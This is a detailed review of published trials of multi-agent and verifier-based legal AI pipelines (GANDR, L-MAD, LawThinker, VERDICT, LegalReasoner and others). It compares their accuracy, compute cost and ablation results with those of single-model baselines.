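Computing resources are the hardest thing to equalise because a pipeline can use more of them in several ways. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts six: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, independent answers, and calls to outside tools. No two designs match on all six, so the proposed rule sets separate conditions for showing a gain and for ruling one out. A trial shows a gain only if the pipeline beats a single model that used at least as much of the chosen resources. It rules out a gain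 if a single model did as well or better without using more of them than the pipeline.

The same paper calculates how many single answers a debate would pay for. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads only the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

single answers, where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For three agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, that is 9 + 12 × 0.5 = 15 answers. A trial that sets such a debate against one answer, or a vote over three, favours the debate.

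The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 14 combinations of model and general benchmark from *Debate or Vote*. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over the same five agents' opening answers 74.7%. The vote also took less computation, because it needed only the opening answers from the debate.

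A trial can state its token budget and still overstate a team's advantage over a single model. Tran and Kiela found that this can happen when researchers limit reasoning tokens through a provider's interface, particularly for Gemini 2.5.

### A critic that cannot change the answer

In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six systems that used the same underlying model, searchable collection of legal texts and citation instruction. Their own system has two agents, a Drafter and a Critic.

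The Drafter receives the question and the eight passages that best match it. It writes five labelled blocks in the order legal writing teachers call CREAC: the conclusion, the rule, an explanation of the rule, its application to the facts, and the conclusion again. After each claim in the explanation and application, the Drafter has to add the identifier of the passage that supports it.

A short program then checks that the five blocks appear in order and that neither conclusion is empty. It does not check the citations or the law.

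The Critic works in a fresh context, receiving the question, the passages and the draft but not the Drafter's reasoning. It splits the draft's explanation and application into separate claims, compares each with the passage cited for it, and labels it supported, partial, unsupported or miscited. The system returns these labels with the answer as an audit trace. The Critic also recommends whether to pass or rewrite the draft.

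If a draft passes the format check, the system returns it regardless of the Critic's recommendation. If it fails, the Drafter rewrites it using the Critic's instructions. After three failed rounds, the system returns the draft marked as failed.

In one published trace, the question was whether a marketing contract dealt with ownership of intellectual property. The draft answer was no, and it cited a revenue-sharing clause. The Critic marked this claim unsupported, and the system released the answer with the warning attached. The claim may still have been true, since no single clause can show that a contract omits a topic.

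Qian and colleagues tested the systems on 185 items from LegalBench and a related collection for testing retrieval. The main underlying model was Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B, an open model from NVIDIA, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer reached the right conclusion. Strict accuracy also required at least one citation, and every citation had to point to a passage the system had retrieved, though the passage did not have to support the claim. The table gives percentages. For the last column, the researchers rescored the same answers, allowing faulty punctuation and small alterations in the citation markers.

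| System | Right conclusion | Strict accuracy | Strict, format forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANDR | 71.9 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| One call, structured prompt | 60.0 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| One call, improved retrieval | 60.5 | 43.2 | 60.0 |
| One call, plain prompt (zero-shot) | 57.3 | 38.4 | 56.2 |
| Researcher and writer agents (CrewAI) | 58.4 | 21.6 | 34.6 |
| Plan, draft, review, rewrite (LangGraph) | 51.4 | 21.6 | 38.4 |

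The plain prompt's 38.4% mostly reflects formatting errors, such as the wrong kind of bracket around a citation. The two agent frameworks introduced a more serious error by citing passages that don't exist. In CrewAI, the researcher agent passed on names of legal doctrines as if they were passage identifiers, and the writer agent cited them. In LangGraph, the model altered real identifiers and then approved the altered versions when it reviewed its own draft. Both frameworks ran on their default recipes, so carefully tuned agents might do better.

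A single call with a structured prompt came closest to matching GANDR. On 38 items GANDR was right and the structured prompt was wrong, and on 17 the reverse was true. Chance would produce an imbalance this large less than 1% of the time. But the 20 employment items account for 11 of GANDR's 21-item lead. Without them the count is 27 to 17, which chance could easily produce. On constitutional law, GANDR did worse, getting 55% of items right against 80% for the structured prompt.

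GANDR's lead over the structured prompt was smaller on every other backbone, at 6.5 points on GLM-4.7-Flash, 3.7 on gpt-5.4-mini and 3.2 on gpt-5.4 (80.0% against 76.8%). The 3.2-point lead amounts to six of 185 answers in a single run. Qian and colleagues think the lead shrinks because stronger models follow citation instructions without help. That explanation does not fit their main result, where GANDR led because it reached the right conclusion more often, and faulty citations lowered the structured prompt's score by only half a point.

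Across five runs of each item, 912 of GANDR's 925 drafts (98.6%) passed the format check at the first attempt. The other 13 never passed, so every answer GANDR released was a first draft from one model call rather than a rewrite. The Critic's labels had no influence on these answers, and the researchers therefore credit no gain in accuracy to the audit. They also could not measure the Critic's effect by switching it off, because the released text would have been the same.

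The rival prompt was the Drafter's prompt plus a six-line checklist for the model to go through before answering, so in practice the trial compared a prompt with the checklist to one without it. Qian and colleagues accept that dropping the checklist may explain part of the lead, and it is hard to see what else could explain it, apart from chance. They leave testing the structured prompt without the checklist to future work.

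An earlier version of GANDR had a stricter rule and released a draft only if at least 95% of its claims passed the Critic's check. With that rule, strict accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. A draft with fewer than 20 claims could pass only if every claim did, and drafts from the two OpenAI models averaged between five and nine. Only 3.6% of runs passed on the first attempt. Most of the rest used up all their rewrites, and the answers got worse. The scoring counted the final text even when the system had marked it as failed, so refusals do not explain the drop. The result is a legal example of the harm from false alarms that the arithmetic of verifiers predicts.

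The audit may still be a useful guide for a human reader. To test it, two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's labels. On the 131 claims where the annotators agreed, 80% of the Critic's flags were justified (its precision), and it flagged 88% of the claims they found under-supported (its recall), which makes its false-accept rate about 12%. It was poor at naming the fault, matching the annotators' exact label only 45.8% of the time.

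The sampling method inflates the recall figure. The researchers took equal numbers of claims with each of the four labels, so the sample held three flagged claims for every one the Critic had passed. The published rates imply that 35 of the 131 claims were labelled "supported" and that the annotators objected to 11 of them, so a lawyer who trusted that label would have been wrong almost a third of the time. If the Critic passed three-quarters of the claims in ordinary drafts and made errors at the same rates, it would catch only about 46% of the under-supported ones. The sample was small, and the annotators were collaborators on the project. They also saw only the claims the Critic had extracted, so the test could not reveal any it had missed.

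On gpt-5.4, GANDR made about 13 model calls per question. The researchers estimate that the whole benchmark cost $10.30 to run with GANDR, against $3.10 with the structured prompt. Nearly all the extra cost comes from producing the trace, so a firm that wanted only the more accurate answers could run the Drafter alone.

### Debates over yes-or-no questions

In L-MAD, the agents do influence the answer. Nguyen and colleagues had three agents with automatically generated personas answer yes-or-no questions like the grocery one. In the consensus version, the agents indicate each turn whether they agree, and the debate continues until they are unanimous or reach a turn limit. At the limit, agreement between two of the three is enough. In the voting version, the agents debate for a fixed number of rounds, typically three, and then each ranks the possible answers.

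The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over three years of questions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best single-model method was a prompt with worked examples. For the other models it was self-consistency, though an IRAC prompt did equally well on Llama.

| Backbone | One answer | Best single-model method | Debate to consensus | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 83.5 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
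| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Compared with a single answer, consensus debate raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by 7.6 points, did not help Qwen3-32B and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than seven points. The two larger Qwen models have similar names, but Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' ability. They argue that fairly capable agents correct one another, a strong model leaves little to correct, and weak agents accept each other's mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only four backbone models.

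The test sets have only 82, 73 and 109 questions, so one answer changes the score on the smallest by 1.4 points. Over all 264 questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B's consensus debate beat the prompt with worked examples by about 13 correct answers. The paper reports the spread across three runs but no significance test for the differences between methods.

A bigger weakness is that the debate used more computation than the self-consistency method it beat. Self-consistency voted on three answers. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, three agents talking for three rounds use as many tokens as 9 to 21 answers, depending on the length of the prompt. The three answers were also generated at a randomness setting of 0.1, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, so a vote could add little. The debate was therefore compared with a very weak form of voting, which on Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 80.7%, slightly below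 a single answer.

The exchange of arguments cannot explain either of the two successes that the paper describes in detail, because in both the first agent found the answer before any other agent had spoken. In one case, a co-owner pays for the upkeep of a property, another co-owner sells his share, and the question is whether the buyer must contribute. Article 253 divides the cost among the owners, and Article 254 lets the owner who paid claim from the buyer. The single model stopped at Article 253 in all three runs, while the first agent in the debate combined both articles in its opening turn. In the other case, the first agent found the overlooked exception in Article 102. The persona or chance may explain these successes. A vote among the three personas without discussion would have separated the effect of the personas from that of the debate.

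Nguyen and colleagues tested the voting version with Qwen3-8B, varying the number of agents from two to five and the number of rounds of discussion from one to five. Accuracy rose modestly with more agents and declined with more rounds. One would expect this if the benefit came mainly from having several opinions.

A split vote does warn that an answer may be wrong. With mid-sized models, the agents split on about a quarter of the questions, and on those they were right 48% of the time, no better than a coin toss. When they were unanimous, they were right about 70% of the time. The researchers suggest sending split votes to a human expert and confidently automating the unanimous ones. Sending split votes to an expert is sensible, but about three in ten of the automated answers would be wrong.

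Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, ran a larger test on GPT-5-mini and found no significant gain. They used 1,250 yes-or-no questions, 250 each from law school exams, the same Japanese competition that supplied L-MAD's questions, US tax law, privacy policies and a general test of logic. A single call competed with three designs:

- three agents who answer, revise twice after reading each other, and vote (nine calls);
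- a plaintiff who argues for "yes", a defendant who argues for "no", and a judge who decides (four calls);
- an agent who answers objections from four critics, all played by one model (about 3.5 calls on average).

The average scores of all four systems were within 1.5 points of each other. The unequal computation strengthens this result, because the pipelines used more than the single call and still did not clearly outperform it. On the privacy questions, three agents scored 89.4 by voting alone and 90.3 after two rounds of revision.

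The averages are similar, but each design gave a different answer from the single call on 7.5% to 10% of the questions. Because the questions were yes-or-no, exactly one of the two answers was right in each disagreement. The debaters were right in 51.9% of their disagreements with the single call, the courtroom in 47.0% and the critics in 42.6%. The debaters' net gain was about four correct answers in 1,250.

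The courtroom design also changed the direction of the errors. Wrong "no" answers made up 82% of the single call's mistakes but 66% of the courtroom's, probably because one agent always argues for "yes". Steging and colleagues give an example from a privacy policy that covers "geolocation data". The single call answered that the policy did not cover location data from Wi-Fi because the clause never mentions Wi-Fi. The plaintiff agent replied that the definition includes any information about a device's position, and the judge agent agreed, which matched the answer key. If "yes" meant that an applicant qualified for a benefit, such a shift would matter to applicants even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

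### Fewer invented clauses, the same wrong contents

Yadav and Gurugubelli's debate pipeline for contracts starts from a measured list of faults. Their audit had shown that models invent clauses, misreport amounts and drop conditions, so they wrote separate challenges for each type of clause. The pipeline takes a model's first extraction and passes each clause through up to six roles, all on one backbone:

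1. A Skeptic challenges the extraction. For a liability cap, it asks whether the exact figure appears in the contract or is just a common one. For an obligation, it asks whether the contract says "shall" or "may" and whether any exception is missing.
2. A Supporter defends the extraction using only verbatim quotations from the contract.
3. If the Skeptic finds that the model extracted the wrong clause altogether, a Re-extractor goes back to the contract, once.
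4. An Arbiter settles any disagreement that remains after two rounds, and keeps the original answer unless the evidence against it is strong.
5. A Verifier searches the contract independently.
6. A Judge reads everything and decides, within two limits. It can add a clause that the first extraction missed only if the Verifier finds it and the debaters agree. It cannot delete a clause that the Verifier has confirmed.

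Yadav and Gurugubelli ran this on 120 contracts with gemma-4-26B-A4B, a small open model. Invented clauses fell 45%, from 524 to 287, but the number of real clauses with wrong contents barely changed, from 642 to 641.

They explain the contrast by what the Skeptic can test. If a clause does not exist, the Supporter has nothing to quote, and that absence is evidence. When the model has misread a real clause, the Skeptic reads the same words with the same tendencies as the model that made the mistake. The published rates imply that the debate lowered the share of detected real clauses with wrong contents only from about 50% to 49%, though this net figure may hide some corrections that new errors cancelled out.

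The Skeptic and the Supporter debated very little. They reached agreement on 99.94% of the clauses, and 88% of the exchanges ended after one round. In 12.8% of cases, the pipeline still changed its answer about whether a clause was present. A second search for the clause, together with the limits on adding and deleting, probably helped more than the debate did.

The paper's trial includes neither generic debate nor a single model that looks for each clause twice, although its abstract states that debate tuned to measured faults outperforms generic debate. The improvement was also uneven. The rate of invented clauses fell by 8.2 points for obligations but only 3.6 for numeric clauses, which had been among the worst for content errors in the audit.

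Yadav and Gurugubelli rank the pipeline first of six systems, ahead of GPT-5.2, on an average of five rankings. The measure closest to what a client needs is the share of real clauses that a system both finds and reports correctly. On that measure, the pipeline raised its backbone model's score from 41.8% to 43.3% and came fourth, while Gemini 3 Flash led with 46.8%. The experiment covers one run on one backbone, which the researchers chose because it had the worst starting score and so the most room to improve.

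### Dividing up long documents

Other pipelines divide a long document among agents. *MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains 950 questions made from 15 British data-protection cases, whose reports average 60 pages. Its agents contribute facts, legal rules, notes on how the rules apply to the facts, and common-sense inferences. A search program picks the most relevant pieces and a final model answers from them, but no component checks another's work. The facts and rules are sections of the original report, so versions that use only those amount to a single model with retrieval, and they serve as the baseline.

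Adding the agents' notes had mixed effects. Jing and colleagues point out that versions with notes produced 44 of the 60 best and second-best results. But five of the eight versions had notes, so they would have produced 37 or 38 if those results were spread evenly across versions.

The type of search made more difference. When the program searched for matching words and supplied five pieces, all five final models did best with the agents' notes. When it searched by meaning instead, every model's top score was higher and four of the five did best without the notes, which seem to have compensated for poor retrieval. GPT-4o-mini, for example, reached 82.1% with notes and word matching, and 84.3% with only the legal rules and search by meaning.

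A Brazilian trial shows how much a result can depend on details of the design. Batitucci, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Orchestration*, compared one detailed prompt with JAMEX, a pipeline that processes criminal decisions of Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça. The task is to fill in a record with seven fields, including the legal thesis, the precedents cited and the legislation. This requires more reading than judgement, but a later judgement could rest on such a record. In JAMEX, a planner assigns fields to specialist agents, and a validator returns faulty entries for correction.

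In a pilot with 300 decisions, the pipeline raised GPT-5's score from 0.833 to 0.927, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then ran two versions on a set of 1,225 decisions. The table gives the average scores.

| Backbone | One prompt | Pipeline, up to 2 corrections | Pipeline, up to 5 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.872 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.726 | 0.669 | 0.682 |
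| Gemma 3 12B | 0.643 | 0.586 | 0.618 |

All three models gained significantly in the pilot, but in the larger runs only GPT-5 gained, and only with one version of the pipeline. GPT-5 did worse than with a single prompt in the version that allowed five corrections and also gave the reviewer more information about earlier requests. Its score for legislation fell from 0.95 to 0.67, mainly because the agents listed provisions that did not belong there, while its score for auxiliary search terms rose from 0.41 to 0.65.

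These averages exclude failed runs, which the researchers discarded. A run failed if any agent produced an invalid output or reached its correction limit. With five corrections allowed, GPT-5 finished 779 decisions with the pipeline and 1,216 with the single prompt. A court could use the single prompt for the decisions the pipeline failed to finish, but it would have paid for both. In the pilot, the pipeline used 129% to 245% more tokens than the single prompt.

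A language model also wrote the reference records, using prompts written by the court's indexing experts. Batitucci and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the single prompt, whose style is closer to that of the experts' prompts. GPT-5 was both the grader and one of the models tested.

### Where the trials agree and clash

The most consistent finding across the trials is that repeated revision makes results worse. GANDR lost 22.7 points when its gate forced rewrites, L-MAD's performance declined with more rounds, and JAMEX's GPT-5 pipeline did worse when the validator could request more corrections. The contract pipeline is a weak counterexample because it rarely went past one round and its rules limited which changes could go through.

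The trials agree less about which models benefit. Some results suggest that pipelines mostly help weaker models. GANDR's lead shrank as its underlying model improved, L-MAD did not improve its strongest model, and three kinds of deliberation did not improve GPT-5-mini. But in the Brazilian trial the strongest model improved while the weaker ones got worse, and L-MAD harmed the weakest model it used. These results are compatible if a pipeline helps only when the model is good enough to follow its instructions but still makes many avoidable mistakes on the task.

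*Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (2026) tested agent methods on two small models. Plan-and-Solve, in which a model writes a plan and then carries it out, scored below the plain model on all eight measures for both. The paper's own method, TALA, beat the plain model on all eight measures with one of the two, InternLM3-8B, scoring 63.7 against 23.6 on one measure. A small model can therefore gain or lose a great deal depending on the agent design. The agent methods all had the same external tools, so the comparison among them is fairer than the comparison with the plain model.

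The two studies that used Japanese Civil Code questions also seem to conflict, since L-MAD improved two of its four backbones and Steging and colleagues found no significant gain. The stronger backbone or L-MAD's weak baseline could explain the difference. Comparing L-MAD's debate with a vote over 15 varied answers from the same model would help decide between these explanations.

None of the trials that found gains gave the single model as much computation as the pipeline. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) reports that a simulated seven-turn juvenile-court debate used 11 to 14 times as many tokens as one model reasoning in a single turn. The paper argues that the extra computation is justified in criminal justice because it produces a full transcript that people can audit. People can audit the transcript, but it may not faithfully explain the decision.

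The pipelines' losses are easier to interpret than their gains, because extra computation cannot explain why a pipeline did worse. Several of the losing pipelines used default designs or ran on small models, so the losses don't show that every pipeline fails. None of these trials used the strongest models of late 2026.

A buyer may not care whether a pipeline's gain comes from dividing the work or from extra computation if the price is acceptable, but the same money could pay for a better model. In Nguyen and colleagues' trial, one answer from Qwen3-32B scored 89.2%, slightly more than three agents on Qwen3-30B-A3B scored by debating to consensus. In Qian and colleagues' trial, GANDR on the cheaper gpt-5.4-mini scored 77.8% for about $2.45, while the structured prompt on gpt-5.4 scored 76.8% for about $3.10. But most of the $2.45 went on GANDR's Critic, which had no effect on the score, so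 the Drafter alone would have given almost the same answers for less than half the price.

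## Tests that remove the verifier or retest it on new questions

An ablation removes one component and repeats the test. This shows what the component contributes in one system and on one set of questions. It can also show that a component is harmful, as it did with GANDR's strict gate for rewrites.

A common flaw in legal ablations is that removing the verifier also removes other things, often search tools and model calls. Suppose a drafting agent is given only the main clause of Article 9 of Japan's Civil Code, while its verifier can fetch the whole article. Without the verifier, the system will miss the exception for groceries more often, but that may be only because no other component had access to it. The drafter might have done just as well alone with the full text. A cleaner test would remove only the verifier's verdict and give the drafter the same documents and the same number of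 model calls.

An ablation can also understate what a component does. If two components catch the same errors, removing either one changes little.

### Checking every search result

Irrelevant documents can make a model's legal judgements less accurate, which is a reason to check what a pipeline retrieves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LegalGraphRAG*, gave a model the correct legal texts for Chinese criminal cases and then mixed in plausible but irrelevant ones. With only the correct texts, the model named the right law articles 74.7% of the time. Two irrelevant documents reduced this to 57.2% and six to 46.8%, and the average error in the predicted sentence grew from 24.3 to 31.7 months. Their pipeline has an Auditor that compares the facts with a checklist of each article's conditions and discards articles that don't apply. The experiment measures the harm that a perfect filter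 would prevent, but it doesn't test how well an Auditor filters.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LawThinker*, built an agent that cannot skip the check. It works in a loop:

1. The model reasons until it needs a statute, a precedent or a rule of procedure, and then calls a search tool.
2. A controlling program intercepts the result and starts the verifier, which runs on the same backbone with different instructions.
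3. The verifier checks whether the result is accurate, whether it is relevant to the facts, and whether using it complies with legal procedure.
4. The model receives the findings and decides whether to keep the result, revise its reasoning or search again. A memory stores confirmed law for later turns.

The accuracy check is more independent of the model than the relevance check. For accuracy, a program can look up an article's official text in a database of 55,347 provisions, so the model cannot confirm an article it has invented. For relevance, the model compares the facts with the elements of the offence. The verifier does not start with a fresh context, because it receives the main agent's reasoning so far, though Yang and colleagues argue that its separate instructions keep it from inheriting the main agent's assumptions.

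Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man who learns that he is not a child's father and asks whether he can reclaim the child support he has paid. A model reasoning directly answers yes and cites Article 985 of China's Civil Code, apparently because it matched the words "unjust enrichment". LawThinker also answers yes but cites Article 122, which the researchers consider the correct ground. A test that scored only the outcome would mark both answers right.

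The example is less clear-cut than they suggest. Both articles deal with unjust enrichment. Article 122 states the general right to get the money back, and Article 985 repeats it with three exceptions, one for payments that fulfil a moral duty. A lawyer for the man might cite both, and the opposing lawyer would certainly want to check the exceptions.

The main test used J1-EVAL, a set of 508 simulated legal situations in which the model plays a trainee, a lawyer or a judge and has to get information from other characters in conversation. Qwen3-32B was the backbone and also played the other characters. Yang and colleagues report that LawThinker improved by 24% on direct reasoning, in which the model works without tools, and by 11% on fixed workflows such as ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Plan-and-Execute, which writes a plan and then carries it out. The plain average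 of the 15 published scores is 57.8 for LawThinker, 46.0 for direct reasoning and about 47 for the three workflows, so LawThinker led both by a similar margin.

More than half of LawThinker's total lead over Search-o1, a method that searches while it reasons but has no separate verifier, came from the two scores for document format. The score for including the required parts of a defence document in the right order rose from 30.8 with direct reasoning to 81.4 with LawThinker. The score for the law cited in criminal trials rose only from 33.9 to 40.4, and Search-o1 reached 39.5. The competing methods had the search tools, which include document templates, but not the checking tools, one of which reviews a document's format. A properly structured defence helps a litigant, but it is weak evidence of better legal judgement.

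The gains were smaller on three benchmarks of ordinary exam-style questions, where LawThinker averaged 62.3%, direct reasoning 55.8% and the best workflow 59.0%.

When Yang and colleagues removed the verifier, performance dropped in all six kinds of situation, most clearly, they report, in legal knowledge questions, consultations and criminal trials. But removing the verifier also removed the database lookup, the format check, a tool that rewrites poor search queries and the step that decides which law goes into the memory. The ablation therefore shows that the verifier and its tools help as a whole. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from judging whether a retrieved article is relevant, the task most like a lawyer's.

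### Memory, statutes and training

Ablations of two systems for predicting Chinese criminal judgments separate some of these influences. Both systems predict the law articles, the charge and the prison term from the facts of a case.

*VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline modelled on a panel of judges. A clerk agent extracts the key facts, an assistant finds statutes, and a drafter proposes a law article. A supervisor approves the draft or rejects it with comments, for up to three rounds, and a presiding agent gives the final decision. The drafter is a small Qwen model with special training on legal predictions, and the other four roles use the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The system also stores past cases and short rules that a model has distilled from them.

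*Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a trial with an appeal. In its system, JurisMMA, one agent extracts the facts and another checks them against the case text. A third retrieves statutes, charges and precedents, and a chief judge agent decides. A defendant agent can object, and if its appeal is strong enough, the chief judge reconsiders.

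The table shows how often each version predicted the right law articles, in per cent.

| Version | VERDICT | JurisMMA on GPT-4o | JurisMMA on Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.6 | 87.2 | 62.4 |
| Without the memory or knowledge base | 86.6 | 65.3 | 38.9 |
| Without the multi-agent workflow | 87.3 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Without the specially trained drafter | 87.6 | not applicable | not applicable |

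In JurisMMA, legal texts mattered more than collaboration for this task. Removing the knowledge base lowered scores by 22 to 24 points, while removing the collaboration lowered them by 5 to 11. In VERDICT, each of the three removals lowered scores by between three and four points.

Both studies removed other parts of the workflow along with the checking. Removing VERDICT's workflow takes out the clerk and the assistant as well as the supervisor, and removing JurisMMA's takes out the division of labour as well as the appeal. The figures for collaboration therefore combine the effect of checking with the effects of extracting facts first and making more model calls.

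The effects of VERDICT's memory and its supervisor are also hard to separate, because the supervisor can consult the memory but the drafter cannot. Liao and colleagues describe a case in which a man at a public barbecue stall hit a stranger with a beer bottle for looking at him, causing a minor injury. The drafter proposed Article 234, on intentional injury. The supervisor rejected the draft after finding a rule in the memory that treats venting anger in a public place as a breach of public order. The system then settled on Article 293, on picking quarrels and provoking trouble, as the court had. A drafter with access to the same rule might have chosen Article 293 the first time. The study does not test this, which would require a version that gives the drafter the memory and removes the supervisor.

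VERDICT's score also depended on the models behind its agents. With the trained drafter but small Qwen models in the other four roles, it scored 83.1%, about the same as a single call to DeepSeek-V3 with retrieved statutes (83.0%).

JurisMMA also shows that the gains from different components can overlap. GPT-4o alone scored 38.0%. The version with only the knowledge base scored 38.7 points higher, and the version with only the collaboration scored 27.3 points higher. Together they added 49.2 points, well below the 66-point sum of their separate gains. This is why removing the knowledge base from the full system lowered the score by 22 points, although adding it to a single model seems to have raised the score by nearly 39.

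With the Qwen model, the system predicted prison terms more accurately when either the knowledge base or the collaboration was removed, which contradicts Kang and colleagues' conclusion that both components help whatever the backbone model. The full system chose the right range of prison terms 18.9% of the time, compared with 21.6% without the knowledge base and 20.7% without the collaboration.

The VERDICT figures in the table come from a retest on new cases. Liao and colleagues collected 8,199 judgments dated after 1 January 2025 so that the models could not have seen them in training. VERDICT did better on these than on the older benchmark, where it scored 85.4%, so its performance is unlikely to come from memorised cases. But the researchers kept only law articles and charges that also appear in the older benchmark, which left 67 articles instead of 99. The retest therefore doesn't show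 how VERDICT handles unfamiliar law, and some of the improvement may come from having fewer articles to choose from.

### A verifier trained on reasoning steps

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the ablation that comes closest to isolating the verifier's effect. The system reads the claim and facts of a Hong Kong court case, identifies the points in dispute, reasons step by step, and predicts whether the court upheld the claim. A verifier scores each step. It is a copy of the system's underlying model, Llama 3.1 70B, with additional training for this task.

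The training scores rate each step in three ways. GPT-4 assessed whether the step fits the facts and the law, and whether it advances the argument. The third rating, called potential, comes from letting a model finish the reasoning from that step several times:

potential = continuations that reach the court's decision ÷ all continuations

A step's score is the lowest of the three ratings, so a step that leads to the right outcome still fails if its law is wrong. If the score is below 0.5, the system classifies the error as one of eight types and applies a matching remedy. It retrieves statutes and precedents for misapplied law and runs a short program for a miscalculated award.

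In one example, a woman slipped in a Hong Kong railway station and sued the operator. The first draft of the reasoning applied strict liability, under which the operator would be liable even if it had been careful. The system flagged this, retrieved the Occupiers Liability Ordinance, and corrected the standard to reasonable care. The operator had cleaned the floor half an hour earlier and inspected it every two hours, so the system predicted that the claim would fail.

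| Version | Correct outcomes (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 80.3 |
| Untrained verifier (two versions) | 78.1 and 78.4 |
| Ten answers, trained verifier picks the best | 76.8 |
| No verification or correction | 74.5 |
| Ten answers, majority vote | about 74 to 75 |

Checking and correcting together added 5.8 points. A verifier without special training accounted for about two-thirds of that gain, and the training added the remaining two points or so. With more than 23,000 test cases, even the two-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

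The ten-answer versions control for computing time, which the other studies in this section do not. A majority vote over ten answers did no better than the system without a verifier, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. When the trained verifier could only choose among ten finished answers, it added 2.3 points. The remaining 3.5 points came with the corrections, which also bring in retrieved law and programs. Of the eight remedies, the one for misapplied law mattered most; dropping it lowered the score by 3.1 points. Part of the apparent benefit of checking therefore comes from looking up the law when a check fails. Prompting that search is still a useful role for a verifier, because irrelevant documents do harm and a system that searches only when something seems wrong will retrieve fewer of them.

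The case descriptions may have hinted at the outcome. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 add facts from the court's own reasoning so that the descriptions contained enough to reach the court's decision. GPT-4 and legal reviewers then screened them for hints of the outcome, but a judge's selection of facts can itself be a hint. Because all versions were given the same descriptions, this affects the 80% result more than the differences between versions.

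The verifier may also have learned partly to predict who wins. Shi and colleagues tested it on 160 steps that people had labelled, and its accuracy was 85.7%. Accuracy fell to 80.6% without the rating for correctness and to 78.3% without the rating for potential, so the potential rating, which draws on the outcome, was more useful. Yang and colleagues criticise LegalReasoner for this, because a step can lead to the right result without being legally proper.

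### An outside test of LawThinker

Developers choose the benchmarks, baselines and settings for their own ablations, so a retest by another group is valuable. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (*LexAgentHallu*, 2026) ran LawThinker, ReAct and Plan-and-Execute on the same five backbones, using 3,414 questions on Chinese law. The group is independent of LawThinker's developers, but some of its members built LRAS, a competing legal agent included in the tests.

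They define hallucination broadly, as any of 27 kinds of error anywhere in a run, including the intermediate reasoning. Nineteen are substantive legal errors, such as citing an article that does not exist, omitting an exception or getting an appeal deadline wrong. The other eight, which they call agent-procedural, are faults in how the agent worked, such as contradicting itself, forgetting a fact or misreading a search result. An LLM grader checked for each kind. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one error of any kind and the percentage with at least one procedural error.

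| Backbone | LawThinker, any | ReAct, any | Plan-and-Execute, any | LawThinker, procedural | ReAct, procedural | Plan-and-Execute, procedural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 | 46.2 | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.1 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 62.7 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 94.0 | 91.6 | 93.3 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.6 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 86.0 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
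| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.7 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 82.3 | 85.5 |

With GPT-5.4, LawThinker made procedural errors in far fewer runs than ReAct, but its overall error rate was the same. That rate could hardly improve, because about 90% of runs contained a substantive error with either framework. With the other four models, LawThinker had the highest overall error rate of the three frameworks. With the two Qwen3.5 models, it also made procedural errors in the most runs, perhaps because a small model handles the additional stage badly.

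Counting the runs with any error treats a run with one error the same as a run with ten, so Zhou and colleagues also measured what share of the possible substantive errors each run contained. With GPT-5.4, the share was 27.9% for LawThinker and 30.2% for ReAct; with Gemini, it was 25.8% and 27.9%. LawThinker did slightly reduce the range of legal errors on the strongest backbone models.

The retest is a weaker test of verification than it appears. ReAct and Plan-and-Execute had the same six checking tools as LawThinker, so it compares compulsory checking with optional checking. LawThinker also ran without its memory tools and with the backbone model's built-in reasoning switched off. It could use its checking tools only in a second pass over the answer, whereas the original design checks each search result before the model reasons from it. The retest therefore casts doubt on whether compulsory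 checking is better in general, but it doesn't refute the original results.

The questions are only partly new. Many come from the three collections that Yang and colleagues used for their exam-style tests, and others come from recent national judicial examinations.

### Right answers with wrong law

Zhou and colleagues also looked at runs that ended in the correct answer to a closed question, one with a fixed answer. On average, 68% of these contained at least one substantive legal error, and 37% contained a procedural one. They call this "right answer, wrong reason":

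rate = correct runs with an error ÷ all correct runs

A model might, for example, pick the right option but cite Article 1062 of the Civil Code, which governs a couple's joint property, as the rule on their joint debts. The measure covers whether the law in the reasoning is correct, not whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

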